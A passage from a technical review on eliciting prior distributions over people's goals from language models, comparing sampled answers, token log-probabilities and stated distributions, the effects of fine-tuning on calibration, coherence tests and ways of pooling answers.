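Instruction-tuned models also did worse than their base models in three other families. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is further evidence that the harm doesn't depend on preference data.

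The base models were poor samplers too. All three missed both five-option targets by at least 0.30. Tuning helped in one case, reducing Llama's error on the 70–30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02.

The comparison between families has a weakness, because the base models were given three worked examples and the tuned models were given a plain request in chat format. Jang and colleagues addressed this by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the weights. They added varying amounts of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. OLMo-2's error was 0.236 with none of the difference from supervised fine-tuning, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 1.25 times as much. Qwen2.5's error at the same three settings was 0.198, 0.459 and 0.519.

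Extra training alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the same base model pretrained on trillions more tokens, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

These results are compatible with the Mistral model's good calibration after supervised fine-tuning because the two tests measure different things. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match the answers in its new training data. If those data contain only one answer per prompt, the model can match them well and stay calibrated on factual questions, yet still fail to vary its answers when a prompt asks it to.

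The choice of fine-tuning data may matter more than the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently produce too little variety. Depending on the model and dataset, answers can vary too little or too much, and fine-tuning can bring the variety closer to the target in either case.

Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for single draws, such as telling it about its bias, showing it 20 examples or giving it a procedure for turning a random number into an answer. The average error across the five targets was between 0.43 and 0.52. When the model instead described the distribution, either in percentages or as a list of 20 examples, the error was 0.03. The prompt had already stated the target, so the model could nearly copy it, which makes the gap less impressive.

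Five other tuned models showed the same pattern to different degrees. Single draws missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests. The average error was 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.29 for GPT-5.4, so results from one post-trained model don't reliably predict results from another.

### Effects on token log-probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives an early example of the effect on token probabilities. It plots the probability the model assigned to lettered answers to exam questions against how often those answers were right. The two matched closely for the pretrained model and much less closely after post-training.

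Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the training from that of the chat format. They compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, using the probabilities of the option letters. The tuned models answered once with the same plain prompt as the base models and once with the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. The averages over the six pairs were:

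| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The paper reports ECE increases of 13.1% and 2.74%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, tuning roughly tripled the error. ECE rose less for the larger model in each family. With the plain prompt, it rose by 0.05 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.02 for the 70-billion one, by 0.20 and 0.07 for the two Qwen models, and by 0.32 and 0.12 for the two Gemma models.

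Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated ECE over all four options, so their result covers more than confidence in the top answer, but it still comes from questions with one right answer. An overconfident model is miscalibrated on such questions because it gives too much probability to wrong answers. In a goal prior, overconfidence would instead take probability away from tea and the cat.

Jang and colleagues read token probabilities from GPT-4o, which provide evidence that doesn't depend on right answers. When they prompted the model to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, the log-probability of A exceeded that of B by 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Without the instruction, the gap was 6.5, so asking for a mixture made the probabilities more lopsided. Getting a 70–30 split from the larger gap would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

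Sampled answers are drawn from the model's probabilities, so reading those probabilities directly doesn't avoid the collapse seen in the samples. It does help with rare goals, because the log-probabilities can still show that tea is more likely than the cat when neither would come up in a thousand calls.

Scoring whole descriptions has another problem in the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that post-trained models often open their answers with words such as "Certainly" or "Sure". A description like "make tea" may then have a very low probability as the start of an answer, even if the model would go on to name that goal.

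### Effects on sampling frequencies

The collapse is clearest in sampling frequencies, where some of the evidence comes from simulating people's survey answers. Jang and colleagues used 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, each with five ordered answers. GPT-4o answered every question 100 times, each time in the role of a person with a given race, sex, age, education, income and political party. The share of responses for each answer differed from that of the real respondents by an average TV distance of 0.46.

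This is partly because the model nearly always gave the same answer for the same person. In a test of 100 combinations of person and question, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Real people who share six characteristics would often disagree. Giving the model the characteristics of real people who had answered each question didn't reduce the error, which was 0.48.

The survey test included no base models, so it can't show how much of the error fine-tuning caused. The evidence for fine-tuning's effect comes from the tests with coins and numbered options.

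Sharpening the distribution also makes sampling more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Suppose two equivalent phrasings give reference odds of coffee against tea of 1.2 to 1 and 1 to 1.2. Switching from the first to the second moves coffee's share only from 55% to 45%. If fine-tuning raises the probabilities to the fifth power, the odds become about 2.5 to 1 and 1 to 2.5, and the same switch moves coffee's share from 71% to 29%, so the two phrasings give clearly opposed priors.

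Jang and colleagues found large effects of this kind on open questions, such as a person's occupation or main source of news. They asked four instruction-tuned models each question 200 times, either in one fixed wording or in ten paraphrases. The paraphrases raised entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, by 0.98 on average, while changes to spaces and punctuation raised it by only 0.01. When asked for an American's city of residence, Qwen3 8B effectively chose among about 1.5 equally likely cities with the fixed wording and 11 with the paraphrases.

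The gain was greatest where the fixed wording had produced the least variety, as the sharpening account would predict, though again there were no base models for comparison. In the survey test, varying the option order and question wording reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36. An apparently firm preference for one answer can therefore depend largely on the exact prompt.

### Effects on stated probabilities

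Stated probabilities can survive the sharpening. Zhang and colleagues argue that a sharpened model tends to return the most probable response to any prompt. If the prompt asks for one goal, that response is "coffee" every time, but if it asks for a distribution, the most probable response is a table of percentages, which may be reasonable.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assigned each of the 50 American states a probability of being the answer to a request to name a state. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. When asked for a single state, the model kept naming California and Texas. Matching the frequencies in training text is only partly good for a goal prior, because it also reproduces the text's reporting bias.

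The survey test gives more direct support. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o in a single call for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, the average TV distance from the real shares was 0.22, less than half the error from sampling. Unlike the targets in the coin test, these shares weren't in the prompt.

Fine-tuning still affects stated numbers, at least when they express confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for the probability, as a percentage, that each option of an MMLU question was right, one option at a time. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 for the tuned models with a plain prompt and 0.61 with the chat template. All six base models also did better than their tuned versions when the models expressed confidence in words such as "high", and when the researchers used the probability of the token "true". The template itself had a mixed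 effect, reducing the error of three of the six tuned models in the "true" test.

One possible cause is that fine-tuning rewards confident answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models favoured such answers whether or not they were correct. The formula for the optimum also applies to these answers, so if "90%" earns 0.2 more reward than "60%", its odds against "60%" rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.2.

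The study's main finding is that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. Models rated the same answers as more likely to be right when the answers appeared in the model's own message rather than the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the model was asked. A prompt that has the model name Maya's most likely goals and then rate them could inflate the ratings in the same way. Listing the goals in the user's message is safer, although the study didn't ask about goals.

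The evidence that tuning makes stated numbers overconfident comes from question answering, whereas opinion surveys provide the evidence that a tuned model can describe a population. The survey evidence is more relevant to a goal prior, but an error of 0.22 is still large. In Maya's case, a model with that error could give coffee a probability of 0.72 when the true share is 0.50.

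## Choosing a method and a model

In the survey test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's error halved when it stated percentages instead of answering as one person at a time. Stated distributions also mostly did better in other studies comparing readouts on the same models, at least for post-trained models. Base models and models trained on records of human behaviour may need a different method. None of these studies used people's goals as the target.

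### Readouts compared on opinions

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five post-trained models how a group of people would answer multiple-choice questions. They used 100 questions from American opinion surveys and 100 from international ones. They also had 346 people rate how likely they were to read each book in a selection. The prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and in one version also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions.

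The models gave their estimates as percentages, as a sequence of 30 letters written in one response, or through the log-probabilities of the option letters. The average TV distances from the real answers were:

| Model | Percentages | Sequence of 30 | Letter log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
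| Claude Opus (2024) | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku (2024) | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |

The log-probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same probability, which would have produced an error of 0.363. The sequences did better, and part of their error comes from their length, since even 30 random draws from the real answers would have an average error of 0.115.

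These sequences aren't independent samples. Counting separate one-letter answers sampled at temperature 1 would have given roughly the errors in the last column, because their frequencies would converge on the probabilities given by the log-probabilities.

Raising the temperature to flatten the log-probabilities reduced GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, but it reduced Llama's only to 0.469. This suggests that the main problem with GPT-4's probabilities was that they were too concentrated, while Llama's had other errors as well.

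People who tried the same task on the American surveys and the books had an error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's percentages. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's lower error reassuring, since earlier research shows that people are bad at guessing the opinions of the opposite political party.

### Readouts compared on behaviour

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models, including reasoning models. Their nine tasks cover moves in economic games, answers to a personality survey, and traits such as age. For each task, they either collected many individual predictions from a model or asked it once for the distribution across the population.

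They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the answers would have to move along their scale to turn one distribution into the other. The table shows two of the tasks. In the first, the model predicts players' opening moves on a scale from 0 to 100, and in the second, answers to a survey item on a five-point scale.

| Model | Opening move, sampled | Opening move, stated | Survey item, sampled | Survey item, stated |
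|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.2 | 10.5 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The opening-move task is the closest to a goal prior, because the model sees the rules of the game but nothing the player has done. On this task, stated distributions reduced the errors of all 13 general-purpose models in the comparison by 44 to 75%.

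The main exception was predicting people's ages from their personality scores, where 11 of the 13 did worse with stated distributions. This may be because each sampling prompt described a different person, which added variety to the answers. A prior for Maya describes one situation, so its prompts wouldn't add this variety.

Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did worse on all nine tasks when it stated the distribution than when its answers were sampled. The standard deviation of its sampled answers was 93% of that of human answers, compared with 53 to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. Training on many people's actual choices may therefore make sampling the better method. However, the evidence comes mostly from this one model. The three other behaviour-trained models in the comparison did better with stated distributions in 14 of 27 results.

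### Why two early papers disagree

Two papers from 2023 seem to give opposite advice. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Just Ask for Calibration*) recommended asking the model to state its probabilities. Hu and Levy (*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*), as summarized by Huang, Diggans and colleagues (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, 2026), argued that reading probabilities from the logits is more faithful than asking the model for a judgement.

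Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on about 1,000 questions from each of three sets, covering trivia, school science and common misconceptions. For their main result, they compared stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, rather than with log-probabilities, because many of the models didn't return token probabilities. For GPT-4, using stated confidence instead of sample agreement reduced ECE from 0.078 to 0.024 on trivia, from 0.219 to 0.201 on science and from 0.445 to 0.350 on misconceptions. However, Claude 1's ECE on science rose from 0.216 to 0.265.

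All five models had been through preference fine-tuning, which can distort token probabilities and sampled answers. Tian and colleagues also found that the log-probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were generally less calibrated after this training than before it.

The two papers also use different standards for a good probability estimate. Suppose a chat model gives "coffee" a token probability of 0.97 but states 55% when asked, and half of the people in Maya's situation want coffee. The token probability more accurately describes what the model will write, but 55% is the better estimate of how many people want coffee. With a calibrated base model, the token probability would already be close to 0.50, so a stated number could only add error.

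That argument for base models is indirect because it relies on their good calibration in question answering. None of Meister and colleagues, BehaviorBench, or Tian and colleagues compared readouts on a base model.

### How much the choice of model matters

Huang and colleagues studied something closer to goals: where people want to travel, which restaurants they would choose and what they would buy. They gave nine open-weight models a list of 300 options and asked for the probability of each. They had no data on what people choose, so the study measures how stable the answers are, not how accurate.

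In a pilot test, they also asked Llama 3.3 70B for a single destination from Indianapolis, 300 times. At a temperature of 0.2, the model named Chicago O'Hare every time. At temperature 1, it named O'Hare in 97% of its answers and Chicago's other airport, Midway, in the rest. At each temperature, about 20 stated distributions together included 34 or 35 destinations.

The paper measures such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is 0 when they are identical. It reports a divergence of 0.61 to 0.64 between single answers and stated distributions, using base-2 logarithms, for which the maximum is 1. Most of its other figures use natural logarithms, for which the maximum is about 0.69. On that scale, the divergence is 0.42 to 0.44.

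| What changed | Divergence (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|
| Single answers instead of stated distributions | 0.42–0.44 |
| Llama 8B to Llama 70B | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B to Llama 405B | 0.50 |
| Llama 70B to Llama 405B | 0.36 |
| Traveller's age | 0.33 |
| Regional airport to large hub | 0.31 |
| Traveller's education | 0.26 |
| Adding any description of the traveller | 0.13 |

Changing the size of the Llama model had a larger effect than any of the changes to the prompt. The 70B and 405B models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the traveller descriptions.

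The comparison has some weaknesses. The 8B model's answers to the same prompt differed from one another by 0.48 on average, about as much as they differed from the larger models' answers, so much of the gap between the 8B model and the larger ones may be noise. For the 70B and 405B models, this variation was only 0.17 and 0.15, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the 0.36 difference between them. But that difference is too close to the effect of age for the study to establish which is larger. The gaps between models were also smaller when the researchers compared them on a single departure airport, at 0.17 to 0.33 for Llama, 0.14 to 0.23 for Qwen and 0.14 to 0.28 for Mistral.

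The prompt changes in the table also change facts, such as the traveller's age, and a good prior should respond to them. Across five paraphrases that kept the facts the same, the study's summary measures of the distributions typically varied by about 10% of their average. Trying a second model may therefore reveal more uncertainty than trying a sixth phrasing.

General ability is a poor guide to which model to try. In BehaviorBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third and fourth out of 20 at predicting individuals, but ninth and eleventh at reproducing the population with sampled answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it stated the distribution, with an average rank second only to Claude Opus 5's. It makes sense to choose a model by how well it predicts distributions with the elicitation method one plans to use.

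### How far opinion surveys resemble goal priors

An opinion survey and a goal prior both describe how a population divides among several options, none of which is the correct answer, and both depend on the people and place in question. Tests on surveys are therefore better evidence than tests on trivia questions for choosing a method and a model.

The book ratings are particularly relevant because wanting to read a book is close to having a goal. They also show how stereotypes can distort a prior. When the prompt named only the group, the models estimated that, on average, 25% of Democrats were "very likely" to read a book, but the real figure was 12%. They estimated that 13% were "very unlikely" to read it, but the real figure was 33%. Giving the models real answers to similar questions greatly reduced these errors.

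Predicting survey answers is only partly like predicting goals. Survey writers supply the options, whereas an assistant often has to come up with the goals itself. Meister and colleagues also chose questions on which groups or countries disagree, while many everyday goals are uncontroversial and hardly ever discussed. Pollsters publish their results, so a model's training data may include information about the answers, but few people publish statistics on what someone wants in the kitchen at 7 a.m. Survey answers may also differ from what people do, because people may answer in ways that make them look good.

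A prior can also have a low average error while giving zero probability to a goal that some people have, and Bayesian updating can never raise that probability. If 2% of people have the goal and the prior is otherwise nearly right, its TV distance from the truth is only about 0.02. This problem is more likely with long goal lists, which have many rare entries, than with survey questions, which usually have a handful of options.

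A method that works for one population may do worse for another. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared stated distributions with World Values Survey results from 66 countries and regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. In tests covering ten countries, writing the prompt in the local language improved the match in over 82% of cases. If Maya lives in Cairo, asking about her in Arabic may help.

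### A decision table

The numbers of calls below are rough suggestions, not thresholds from experiments.

| Model and access | Goals | Calls | First choice | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with log-probabilities | Short fixed list | About 100 scored strings | Token probabilities, added up over wordings | Preference fine-tuning hasn't sharpened them, and rare goals get exact values | Reporting bias and missing wordings |
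| Base model with log-probabilities | Open | Several hundred short answers | Sampling frequencies, then token probabilities for the common wordings | The samples find goals and combine their wordings | Rare goals may never appear |
| Post-trained model, with or without log-probabilities | Short fixed list | 5–20 | Stated distribution, averaged over list orders and phrasings | It was closest to human data in most comparisons | Stereotyped shares that look precise |
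| Post-trained model, with or without log-probabilities | Dozens or hundreds of fixed goals | 20–100 | Stated distribution over groups of goals, then within each group | A single long list leaves many goals at zero | An error in a group's share affects every goal in it |
| Post-trained model, with or without log-probabilities | Open | 50–150 | Varied prompts to propose goals, then a stated distribution over the combined list | How often the model proposes a goal doesn't affect its probability | The model may never propose a common but dull goal |
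| Reasoning model, usually without log-probabilities | Short fixed list | 5–20 | Stated number of people out of 100 | Sampled answers tend to repeat the most likely goal | The model may look for one correct answer |
| Model trained on human behaviour | Short fixed list | 100 or more | Sampling frequencies, checked against a stated distribution | Sampling suited Centaur-70B better on all nine tasks | Other models of this kind gave mixed results |
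| Any chat model | Short fixed list | 1 | One stated distribution | It gives every goal a number without needing log-probabilities | One answer can't show how much the numbers vary |

A reasoning model can follow the same steps as other post-trained models when the list of candidate goals is long or open. If a post-trained model returns log-probabilities, you can still use them to rank rare goals that get the same rounded percentage.

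The advice on long lists comes from Huang and colleagues' travel experiment. For departures from Indianapolis, the first response from Llama 3.3 70B gave a nonzero probability to only 19 of the 300 airports, and 20 responses together covered 32. The most likely destinations were fairly stable, but 37 to 40% of the probability was outside the top five, where the answers varied more. A few calls may therefore be enough to identify the leading goals but not to estimate the rare ones.

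The probabilities also needed correcting because they often didn't sum to 1. Across nine models, only 40% of responses had totals between 0.95 and 1.05. The typical total was 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.29 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Four kitchen goals and an open-weight base model

Suppose Maya's list of goals is making coffee, making tea, feeding the cat, making toast and "something else". With an open-weight base model, the first choice is to add up the probabilities of the different wordings of each goal.

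A bare opening such as "She wants to" can leave little probability on the listed goals. Adding a few worked examples helps, each describing a person in a different place and the first thing that person wants to do. The examples should avoid kitchens and hot drinks, since one that ends with coffee could make coffee more likely for Maya.

Six wordings for each of the four goals and five phrasings of the prompt give 120 strings to score. Suppose the totals, averaged over the phrasings, are 0.36 for coffee, 0.12 for tea, 0.16 for the cat and 0.08 for toast. The remaining 0.28 includes missing wordings and text that doesn't name a goal, so it isn't the probability of "something else". If a separate batch of sampled answers gives an estimate of 0.10 for "something else", the four goals share the other 0.90 in proportion to their totals. The prior is then 0.45 for coffee, 0.15 for tea, 0.20 for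 the cat, 0.10 for toast and 0.10 for something else.

As a check, one can ask a post-trained model how many of 100 people in Maya's situation would want each goal first. If the answers are 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10, the total variation distance between the two priors is 0.10. Agreement this close is mildly encouraging, though both models may have learned the same reporting bias. If the second model's answer for coffee were 90 instead, it would be worth collecting real data before relying on either prior.

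### An open-ended goal list and a commercial chat model

Suppose a writing assistant has to guess what someone wants when they open a blank document at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The list of candidate goals is open-ended, and the assistant runs on a commercial chat model that doesn't return log-probabilities.

The first step is to find candidate goals. The system could make 60 calls with six prompts, half asking for one goal and half for ten, including routine ones. It would then merge duplicates and ignore how often each goal came up. Suppose this leaves 24 goals in six groups, such as letters and emails, reports, and notes for a meeting.

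The system next asks how many of 1,000 such users would want something from each group, with "something else" as a seventh option. It asks separately how the users in each group divide among its goals. If 300 of the 1,000 users want to write a letter or email, and 50 of every 1,000 users in that group want to write a complaint, the probability of a complaint is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015.

One round of these questions takes seven calls, so ten rounds with the options in different orders take 70. The system averages the results, makes them sum to one and gives a small probability to any goal that got zero in every round. Finding the candidates takes another 60 calls, for a total of 130.

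Asking a model from a different company the same questions is worth another 70 calls. If one model gives letters and emails a probability of 0.30, the other gives 0.10, and no records show which is closer, averaging them to 0.20 is a reasonable compromise. Averaging also keeps a goal on the list if either model gives it a high probability.

Once the company has some usage data, it can add real shares from similar situations to the prompt, such as how often people did each thing after opening a blank presentation. When Meister and colleagues added real answers to five similar questions, the written sequences became more accurate for every model except GPT-3.5.

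## Testing and correcting the prior

One can test a prior by checking whether its probabilities are consistent with one another or by comparing them with records of what people wanted. The consistency check needs only more calls to the model, so it can be done before a system has any users. It can show that a prior is wrong, but consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate.

### Tests that need no recorded goals

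| Test | Questions, each in a separate call | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reword | How likely is "make tea"? And "brew a cup of tea"? | Equal |
| Reorder | The same list in several orders | Equal |
| Split | Tea? Tea with milk? Tea without milk? | The two parts sum to the whole |
| Negate | Does she want tea first? Something other than tea? | Sum to 1 |

Each question should go in a separate call, because a model that sees its earlier answers can make the new ones agree with them. It also helps to repeat one question unchanged, since the answers to two different wordings may differ no more than the answers to two identical calls.

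A model can pass the negation test and fail the split test, as people do. People usually give an event and its opposite probabilities that sum to about 1, but they tend to give the parts of an event more total probability than the whole. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) discusses this tendency, which Tversky and Koehler explained in 1994 by suggesting that naming the parts draws attention to them.

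Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these amounts to a split test:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

All four models deviated from zero in the way people do. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

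One possible explanation for totals above 1 is that each judgement mixes the underlying probability with a prior centred on one half. A true probability p comes out as (1 − 2k)p + k, where k measures the strength of the pull toward one half. For n goals that exclude each other and cover every case, the answers sum to 1 + (n − 2)k. With two goals the total is exactly 1, which would explain why the probabilities of a statement and its negation appear to add up correctly. With Maya's four goals and k = 0.1, true probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.50, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.18, a total of 1.2. If this account holds, subtracting k before rescaling would recover the true values, but only dividing by the total would leave the distribution over goals too flat. These models are old, and nobody has tested the formula on goals.

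Making probabilities coherent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B for the probabilities of complementary dice events, such as rolling a 5 and rolling anything else. Across 1,728 such pairs, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by an average of 0.13. Dividing each answer by its pair's sum almost removed the incoherence but slightly raised the mean squared error, from 0.060 to 0.065. Putting both questions in one prompt and letting the model reason first improved both coherence and accuracy.

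Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For negation, if the model gives an event probability p and its opposite q, the profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The trader's profit is zero when p and q sum to 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. If a model gives tea 0.2 and "something other than tea" 0.9, the profit is 0.02. The trader's best price for tea is then 0.14, found by averaging the log-odds of 0.2 and 0.1 (1 − 0.9) and converting the result back to a probability.

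In the paper's tests, forecasters with more consistent answers also had better Brier scores, and for some checks on conditional probabilities the correlation exceeded 0.9. A forecaster that used this kind of trading to make its own answers consistent improved on the checks it was built to satisfy, but not on other checks or in forecast accuracy. Consistency therefore seems more useful for choosing between models than for improving one.

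*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that seven current models pass an easy test of consistency, since the probabilities they gave to a set of exclusive states typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. The harder test was whether their probabilities obey the law of total probability, P(X) = sum of P(z) × P(X | z), where z is something the model must infer from the prompt. For Maya, z could be whether she slept badly. Suppose the model gives that a probability of 0.4, and gives tea 0.05 if she slept badly and 0.30 if she slept well. Its probability for tea should then be 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.20. If it answers 0.30 when asked directly, the gap is 0.54 in log-odds.

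The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting contradictions. If σ² is the variance of the gap between wordings, the lasting part is the square root of

(average squared mean gap) − σ²/3

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26. The lasting part of this gap was 0.28 for Gemini, measured on a subset of the questions, and 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that included zero. Averaging over wordings should therefore help GLM much more than Gemini.

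In every model, answers were less accurate when the direct answer and the sum were far apart. Error was 2 to 5 times as high when they differed by more than 0.5 as when they differed by less than 0.1. But a large gap doesn't show which of the two is less accurate. The direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the sum was usually worse for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The questions were about faulty pumps and unreliable news sources, so how often a goal prior would fail is still unknown.

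### Does the model update from its own prior?

A separate test checks whether the change in a model's probabilities after it sees a piece of evidence is consistent with Bayes' theorem. For each pair of hypotheses, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares the expected update (the log of the likelihood ratio) with the observed update (the change in the log-odds). Its Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two over many cases.

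In Maya's case, filling the kettle has a likelihood of 0.6 under coffee and 0.9 under tea, so the expected update to the log odds is ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41. Suppose the model's odds of coffee against tea are 2.5 before it learns about the kettle and 2.07 afterwards. The observed update is then ln(2.07/2.5) = −0.19, less than half of what Bayes' rule requires.

Imran and colleagues found something close to this in base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. They used token probabilities on cases such as whether a fan of "social observers" prefers Jane Austen or Shakespeare. In the ten models they tabulate, the BCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was mostly higher for larger models, but the observed updates were only 0.30 to 0.48 times the expected ones. The BCC doesn't reflect this shortfall, because a correlation stays the same when every update shrinks by the same factor. The slope of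 observed against expected updates is therefore worth reporting too.

The BCC also doesn't measure whether the prior is right. It uses only changes in log-odds, so a model that starts at 0.97 for coffee and updates perfectly gets a perfect score. A low score still suggests that the elicited numbers don't act as a prior in the model's inferences. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the measure to stated probabilities and to probabilities read from a model's internal activity, so researchers can also apply it to chat models.

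### Combining answers from several prompts

Once the tests have produced several versions of the prior, there are two common ways to combine them. A linear pool averages the probabilities. A logarithmic pool averages the log-ratios between goals, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of each goal's probabilities and normalising. They can disagree about which goal is more likely:

| | Coffee | Tea | Cat |
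|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Average of log-ratios | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The logarithmic pool lowers the cat's probability because 0.01 is very low on a log scale. If one prompt yields a probability of zero for the cat, the pooled probability is also zero, however high the other answers are.

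Whether to average log-ratios or probabilities depends on why the prompts disagree. If each wording multiplies the odds by some random factor, averaging log-ratios reduces the noise. If one prompt may be right and the other wrong, averaging probabilities (the linear pool) keeps some probability on both answers. The linear pool is usually safer for a prior, because evidence can more easily correct a goal that starts with too much probability than one that starts with almost none.

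*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) uses a linear pool. A language model rephrased a system message and a user message ten times each, and combining them made 100 prompts. Each prompt asked for the mean and standard deviation of every weight in a simple predictive model, such as how strongly a sensor reading predicts a urinary infection. For each weight, the prior is a mixture of the 100 resulting bell curves, with random mixing proportions that are equal on average. Adding more prompts made less and less difference. The equivalent for Maya would be to average 100 stated distributions.

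Capstick and colleagues tested the infection task on private records of 78 people with dementia, which the language models can't have seen in training. With about 15 labelled cases, the elicited prior was as accurate as an uninformative prior was 220 days later in the study. On a simple artificial task, its error was a tenth of the uninformative prior's after five examples, but the advantage had disappeared after 20. These priors are over a predictive model's weights, so they are only an analogy for priors over goals. The elicited prior also differed from the one implied by the language model's own predictions, which is another reason to do the Bayesian update outside the language model.

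Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, start from log-ratios and allow for prompts that contain different evidence. For prompt i, let yᵢ be the log-ratio of coffee to tea. Their model is

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise

where u is a log-ratio shared by all prompts and δᵢ is the known effect of the evidence in prompt i. They assume that the noise is normal with variance σ², and that u has a normal prior centred on zero with precision τ. Cheng and colleagues find the most probable u by gradient descent, but with these assumptions it also has a simple formula for m prompts:

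u = sum of (yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²)

Suppose three prompts give log-ratios of 1.0, 1.9 and 0.7, and the second mentions a coffee machine, which is known to double the odds of coffee (δ = 0.69). Averaging the raw log-ratios gives odds of 3.3 to 1 for coffee. Subtracting δ from the second log-ratio before averaging gives 2.6 to 1, and with τσ² = 0.25 the estimate shrinks to 2.4 to 1. If no prompt contains evidence and τ is close to zero, the method is a logarithmic pool. A larger τ moves the result closer to equal probabilities.

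The method also gives an interval for u. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small Gemma and Llama models which alphabet shift had produced a random string of letters. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model clearly favoured some. Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred a shift of 3, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses it. In the second experiment, they asked questions about people without giving the information needed to answer them, and estimated how far each model leaned towards a stereotype.

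The evidence term was constant in both experiments, so they don't test the part of the method that separates evidence from prior. In practice, someone using the method would also have to know how much a coffee machine changes the odds. The narrow intervals only show that the models' preferences were stable across prompts, which could also happen if those preferences came from a stable stereotype.

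### Scoring against recorded goals

The decisive test uses episodes in which an observer recorded a person's situation and later learned that person's goal, either by asking or by watching until the person finished. The system elicits the language model's prior given only the situation, then uses the log score to grade it against the true goal.

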